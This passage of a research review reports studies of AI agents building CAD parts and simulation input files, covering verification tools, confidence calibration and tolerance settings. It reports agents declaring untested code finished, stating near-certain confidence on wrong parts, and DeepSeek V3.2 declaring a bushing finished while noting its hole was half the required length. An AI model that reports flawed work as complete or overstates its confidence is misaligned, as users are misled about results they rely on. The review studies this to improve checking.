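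Measurements helped much less when the final code did not have to be measured. In a further 156 attempts, the agents received the same measurements but could declare new code finished before it was measured. Only 67.6% of the parts they declared finished were correct, and silent failures rose from 5 to 14. The rise in silent failures could be chance, and two of the four models ran this version three months after the original. But the finite element study found a similar gap in checking. SimpleAgent required an error-free run before submission but did not require a test of the submitted version, and 14 of its 146 wrong submissions contained changes that the agent had never tested.

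### Did confidence match the measurements?

The agents also estimated the probability that each part met every requirement. In single attempts, their average confidence was 0.97, although only 64% of the parts were correct. To measure the mismatch, Rodrigues and colleagues divided the attempts into five equal groups by confidence and averaged the gap between stated confidence and the share of correct parts. This calibration error was 0.32 for single attempts, 0.09 with tool use and 0.11 with several agents.

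Part of the improvement is probably easy to achieve, because an agent that sees its code fail to build a solid has an obvious reason to lower its confidence. Wrong parts that do build are harder to recognise, and these silent failures had an average confidence of 0.93 across all three set-ups. Qwen3.7-Max gave a confidence of about 1.0 whether its parts were right or wrong, with or without tools.

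In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 used the measuring tool to build an L-shaped bracket and declared it finished with a confidence of 0.95. The bracket failed the checks of depth, volume and centre of mass, but a single mistake may have caused all three failures. The request could mean that the base was 40 mm deep including the 8 mm upright wall, or 48 mm with the wall added outside. The grader used the first reading, while an engineer who judged the parts without seeing the grader's verdicts used the second. If Haiku also used the second, the tool's measurements would have matched its reading of the request.

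Without this task, silent failures fall to 11.1% for single attempts, 1.4% for tool use and zero for several agents. Excluding the ambiguous bracket therefore changes the rates but not the finding that measuring helps.

DeepSeek V3.2 failed more clearly on a bushing. The central hole should have been 30 mm long but stopped after 15 mm. The tool measured it at 15 mm, and the agent noted in its final reply that the hole was only half the required length. It still declared the part finished, with a confidence of 0.60.

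### Would stricter tolerances help?

Rodrigues and colleagues regraded all the parts with narrower and wider tolerances. The table gives the number of silent failures out of 156.

| Tolerance | Single attempt | Tool use | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the published width | 33 | 17 | 14 |
| Half | 22 | 5 | 4 |
| Published | 22 | 5 | 4 |
| Double | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Four times | 15 | 5 | 4 |

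Halving the tolerances changed no verdict, so none of the accepted parts had been close to the limit. Widening them to four times the published width still left 24 of the 31 silent failures, including all nine from the set-ups with measurements. Most silent failures were therefore gross errors, such as a missing recess or a hole in the wrong place, rather than rounding errors.

Simulations show a similar pattern. *MarkovSim* (2026), which describes a simulation agent, reports that results from sound models fell well within its tolerance, while results from models with errors fell outside it by an even wider margin. However, it used only six test problems.

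Choosing the right quantities to check can matter more than setting strict tolerances. The first version of the design grader didn't check hole depth, and it passed a plate whose holes were 5 mm deep in 8 mm of material. It would have passed the plate even with a narrower tolerance on the diameter. When Rodrigues and colleagues added checks of depth, position and centre of mass, 18 of 519 earlier verdicts changed from pass to fail, and none changed from fail to pass.

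### Solving the wrong problem accurately

As in data analysis, none of these tests helps much if the agent has misunderstood the request. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three models write input files for MOOSE, a finite element program, from 220 descriptions. Between 41% and 60% of the files that ran described a different problem from the one requested, often with a wrong coefficient or boundary condition. When Song and colleagues compared solutions with the correct ones on a subset of the tasks, the median error was 193% for files with a known violation and 0.004% for files that passed every check.

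Their verifier reads the equations from the input file and compares them with a specification, much as the rule-based checks on data operations compare a query with recorded facts. It caught nearly all planted errors. But when the model wrote the specification itself, revising the file with the verifier's report often made it worse. GPT-5.4's files were less faithful to the request after it used the report than after an ordinary self-check. In 30 of the 54 cases where using the report made GPT-5.4's file worse, the model had changed the file to match its own misreading and introduced new errors.

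When experts wrote the specification, the report beat the self-check for all four models tested. So an exact comparison can find and help repair wrong physics that still converges to a plausible answer, if someone has stated the intended problem correctly.
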